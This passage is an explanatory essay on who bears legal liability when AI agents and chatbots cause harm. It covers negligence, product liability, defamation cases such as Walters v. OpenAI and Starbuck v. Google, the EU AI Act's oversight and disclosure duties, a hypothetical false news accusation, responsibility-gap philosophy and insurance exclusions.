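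The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts. The airline relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a company that puts a clear disclaimer in evidence might do better. But contract terms bind only those who agree to them. Brokers can use them to pass an agent's trading losses to customers, whereas a news site has no contract with the person it falsely accuses.

### Negligence without an employee

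In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It does not bind courts, but courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*.

An employer normally pays for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that this rule cannot extend to AI, because it applies only to wrongs committed by another legal person. Replacing a clerk with an agent could therefore leave a victim worse off. If a bank clerk carelessly emails someone's tax return to a stranger, the bank is liable. If an agent does it, the victim must show that a person was careless in choosing, testing or supervising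 the agent, or bring a different claim, for example under data protection law.

There are exceptions for duties that an organisation cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. The hospital would probably be liable for harm its AI caused even if it had chosen the system carefully.

According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce suggests that courts assessing a chatbot's false statement should focus on the careless decisions that allowed it, such as those about testing and deployment. A company's own test results could then become evidence against it. A publisher that had seen most of its scripts fail, as The Washington Post did, would struggle to argue that the next invented quotation was unforeseeable.

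Choosing not to review the output could also be negligent. American judges sometimes treat skipping a precaution as negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L* (*B* < *PL*). On the earlier estimate of what a check costs and prevents, skipping it would be negligent under this test if a typical error caused more than about £555 of harm. English courts weigh the same factors without a formula.

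Developers may also be sued. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that makers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for later harms they could not have foreseen. If several careless companies contributed to the same harm, a claimant may only need to show that each company's contribution was material.

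California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else.

Courts are also reluctant to award damages for negligence when one stranger causes another a purely financial loss. Someone who sells shares after reading a false AI-written report of a company's bankruptcy probably can't recover the loss from the news site.

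### Product liability and its limits

Under product liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it took every reasonable step to prevent it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise from updates or from what the system learns after the sale, if the updates or learning remain within its control. When technical complexity makes a case hard to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely.

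The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or personal data files. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for pure economic loss. If an agent wiped a family's photo archive, the family might have a claim, but a company whose agent paid £80,000 to a forger would not. The directive also excludes information itself from its definition of a product, so an article is not defective merely because it is false.

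English product liability is probably narrower still. Slaughter and May think it is relevant only where AI forms part of a physical product, such as a household appliance. The EU dropped a proposed directive that would have made fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, which leaves negligence mostly to national law.

### Defamation by software

In England a publisher can commit libel without meaning to. Cochrane's *Artemus Jones in the 21st Century* (2026) recalls *Hulton v Jones* (1910), in which a newspaper had invented an adulterer called Artemus Jones and a real barrister of that name sued. The House of Lords held that the newspaper's intention was irrelevant if reasonable readers thought the article was about him.

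Cochrane represented Anna Melton in a similar case. In 2025 the Daily Mail published a confession of cocaine use at a child's party under her name, with details that matched her family. She suspected AI was involved, but the publisher denied it and said it had made up the name. It later apologised and paid substantial damages. If a newspaper can't defend itself by saying it invented a person, it is unlikely to succeed by saying an AI model did.

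OpenAI won the best-known American case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told the journalist Frederick Riehl that the radio host Mark Walters was involved in embezzlement. According to *AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us* (Tedone, 2026), the Georgia court rejected the claim for three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not proved fault, and he had no recoverable damages. Riehl knew ChatGPT's limits, had seen several warnings, and found out that the accusation was false before acting on it, so he was in effect the human in the loop. An unattended news site has nobody in that role, and it presents its stories to the public as true.

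In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court allowed a larger claim to continue. The activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 false outputs from Google's AI, including invented accusations of rape. If he is a public figure, he will have to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This is hard to prove if no employee saw the statements. But Starbuck had complained publicly since 2023, and all 22 outputs came after two letters to Google's legal department.

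The judge accepted Starbuck's allegations only to decide whether the case can go ahead. Google assumed at this stage that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not rule on that. Some of the evidence is also weak. The claim that 2,843,917 users received false statements comes from Google's AI, which Starbuck accuses of making things up.

A Munich court went further in May 2026, holding that AI summaries linking two publishing companies to fraud were Google's own content (LG München I, 2026). Google therefore could not rely on the legal protection for companies that merely host or link to other people's material. The summaries had apparently confused the publishers with other businesses. The publishers won an injunction on most points, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, even though Google argued that the text no longer appeared. Google plans to appeal, according to ASIS International.

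### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't generally require them to approve each output, so a human on the loop may be enough. The National Law Review reports that the duties for the uses below have been postponed to 2 December 2027.

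| Field | High-risk | Not listed as high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Assessing people's creditworthiness; pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance | Detecting financial fraud; ordinary trading and supplier payments |
| Law | Helping courts, or bodies that resolve disputes out of court, to research and apply the law | Drafting claims or briefs for a client |
| Journalism | None specifically | Writing and publishing news |

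The oversight duty would therefore not cover most of the agents in the earlier cases, even if they operated in the EU. Garfield's solicitor reviews its letters because of the SRA's conditions, and court rules require American lawyers to verify citations.

Article 50 is more relevant to news sites. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI to generate text informing the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that the text is AI-generated. An exception requires both that the text has gone through human review or editorial control and that a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Emilio Salmeri answers for Redazione Zero's stories but doesn't read them before publication, so the site probably has to keep its AI label. He could argue that his charter and verifier agents amount to editorial control, but accepting that argument would let almost any automated site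 avoid the rule.

A victim gains little directly from either duty. The Munich court noted that the Act adds only a complaint to the supervisory authority to the remedies victims already have under other laws.

### A false accusation at two in the morning

Suppose a small company runs an unattended news site in an English town. One night its agent reads that police have charged a builder called Paul Marsh with fraud, and it publishes the story with a photograph of another local builder of the same name. A verifier agent passes the story because the name and charge match the police statement. By breakfast, 3,000 people have read it and a customer has cancelled a job with the wrong man. The founder could have stopped the story by reading it first.

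| Possible defendant | Likely defence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the site | Nobody meant this Paul Marsh, and the story carried an AI label | Weak, since intention is irrelevant and the site presents its stories as news |
| The founder | He never saw the story | Doubtful if he set the agent up to publish |
| The firm that built the newsroom agent | It only supplied the software | Depends on how far it took part in publishing |
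| The developer of the language model | It only licensed a general-purpose model | Probably strong, unless it can stop further publication |
| The web host | It did not write or choose the story | Fairly strong until someone complains |

The taskforce's test is whether someone "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Someone who reviews the output is more likely to meet this test, but so is someone who deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. The founder therefore can't avoid being a publisher by not reading the stories. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* describes commercial websites that use AI to generate their content as potentially the most straightforward case.

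Marsh must also show that the story caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to his reputation. The story's readership and the cancelled job would help him show this. The company can't prove the accusation true, and it can't rely on the defence of honest opinion because the accusation is a statement of fact. A public interest defence requires the publisher to have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. It is hard to see who held that belief when nobody had read the story before publication, although the founder might say that he reasonably trusted the system.

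The company's best option is probably an offer of amends, the procedure that the Daily Mail's publisher used with Melton. The company would correct the story, apologise and pay compensation, which a judge can set if the two sides disagree. Marsh could defeat this defence by proving that the company knew or had reason to believe that the story was false and about him. The procedure may therefore be easier to use for a company whose site runs unattended than for one whose editor had doubts and published anyway.

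In the US, Marsh would normally have to prove at least negligence, and the site's testing and past errors would be important evidence. In Germany, he could seek an injunction without proving fault, but would generally need to prove it to get damages. He could not use the revised EU product liability directive to claim compensation for the lost job or the damage to his reputation.

### Whether anyone deserves the blame

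Marsh can probably get compensation, but it is less clear whether anyone deserves blame for the accusation. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be nobody to blame. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. A machine that keeps changing its own rules as it learns can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict. Holding either responsible would then be unjust because they lacked enough control, and the machine can't be held responsible either. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, which leaves society with outcomes for which nobody can justly be blamed.

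Today's language models mostly don't retrain themselves while working, but their output is still hard to predict, so the argument applies to them reasonably well. Its weakness is that it requires foresight of the specific harm. The founder could have known that his agent would sooner or later accuse somebody falsely, even if he could not have known that it would accuse Paul Marsh.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish worries that some human operators will absorb the blame for systems over which they had little control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although the automation had shaped both their skills and the emergency. A clerk who must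 approve 1,000 payments a day could be in a similar position. The Pinsent Masons associate's position was different, because the program repeatedly recommended a check that would have taken minutes.

A common reply to Matthias is that whoever deploys a system for their own benefit, knowing it will sometimes fail, accepts the risk. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp defend a related view in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023). They argue that there is no responsibility gap, because some harms are nobody's fault and the rest can be traced to people, such as designers, manufacturers or regulators, who allowed an unacceptable risk.

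This reply is convincing for the founder, who chose to publish without review and could have stopped at any time. It is weaker for a retail investor who connects an agent to a brokerage account. She accepts the risk when she agrees to the terms, but the broker and the developer know far more about how often such agents fail. Making her bear every loss because she deployed the agent could turn her into one of Elish's crumple zones. The reply also justifies compensation better than it justifies blame. A law can fairly make the founder pay for a harm he took every reasonable precaution to prevent, but that doesn't show he did anything wrong.

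Delaware might add another possible defendant, the autonomously run firm itself. Claims Journal (2026) reported that officials there had unveiled a plan for a legal structure, the AIC, that would give such firms corporate personhood. A victim could then sue the firm even if no human managed it, but would collect only what the firm owned, unless the law also required it to hold capital or insurance.

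### Insurance

Some insurers now exclude AI losses, though others sell cover for them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest one for general liability policies removes cover for injury, property damage and a category that includes libel. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. The specialist firm Armilla began selling cover for failures of AI systems in 2025, with backing from Lloyd's of London insurers. There seems to be no public count of how many policies contain an exclusion.

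Standard American general liability policies already exclude libel by businesses engaged in publishing, so publishers usually buy separate media liability insurance. If that insurance excluded AI, an unattended news site would have to pay Marsh's claim itself. Clients of English law firms are better protected, because the SRA limits what insurers can exclude from the firms' compulsory cover.

Insurers have reason to be wary of agents that run on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a £100,000 claim in a year. It expects to pay £1 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about £315,000, so a modest reserve will cover most bad years. If one faulty update would make all 1,000 agents fail together, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying £100 million in a year. The insurer could exclude AI altogether,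 or cap its total payments for claims from the same model.
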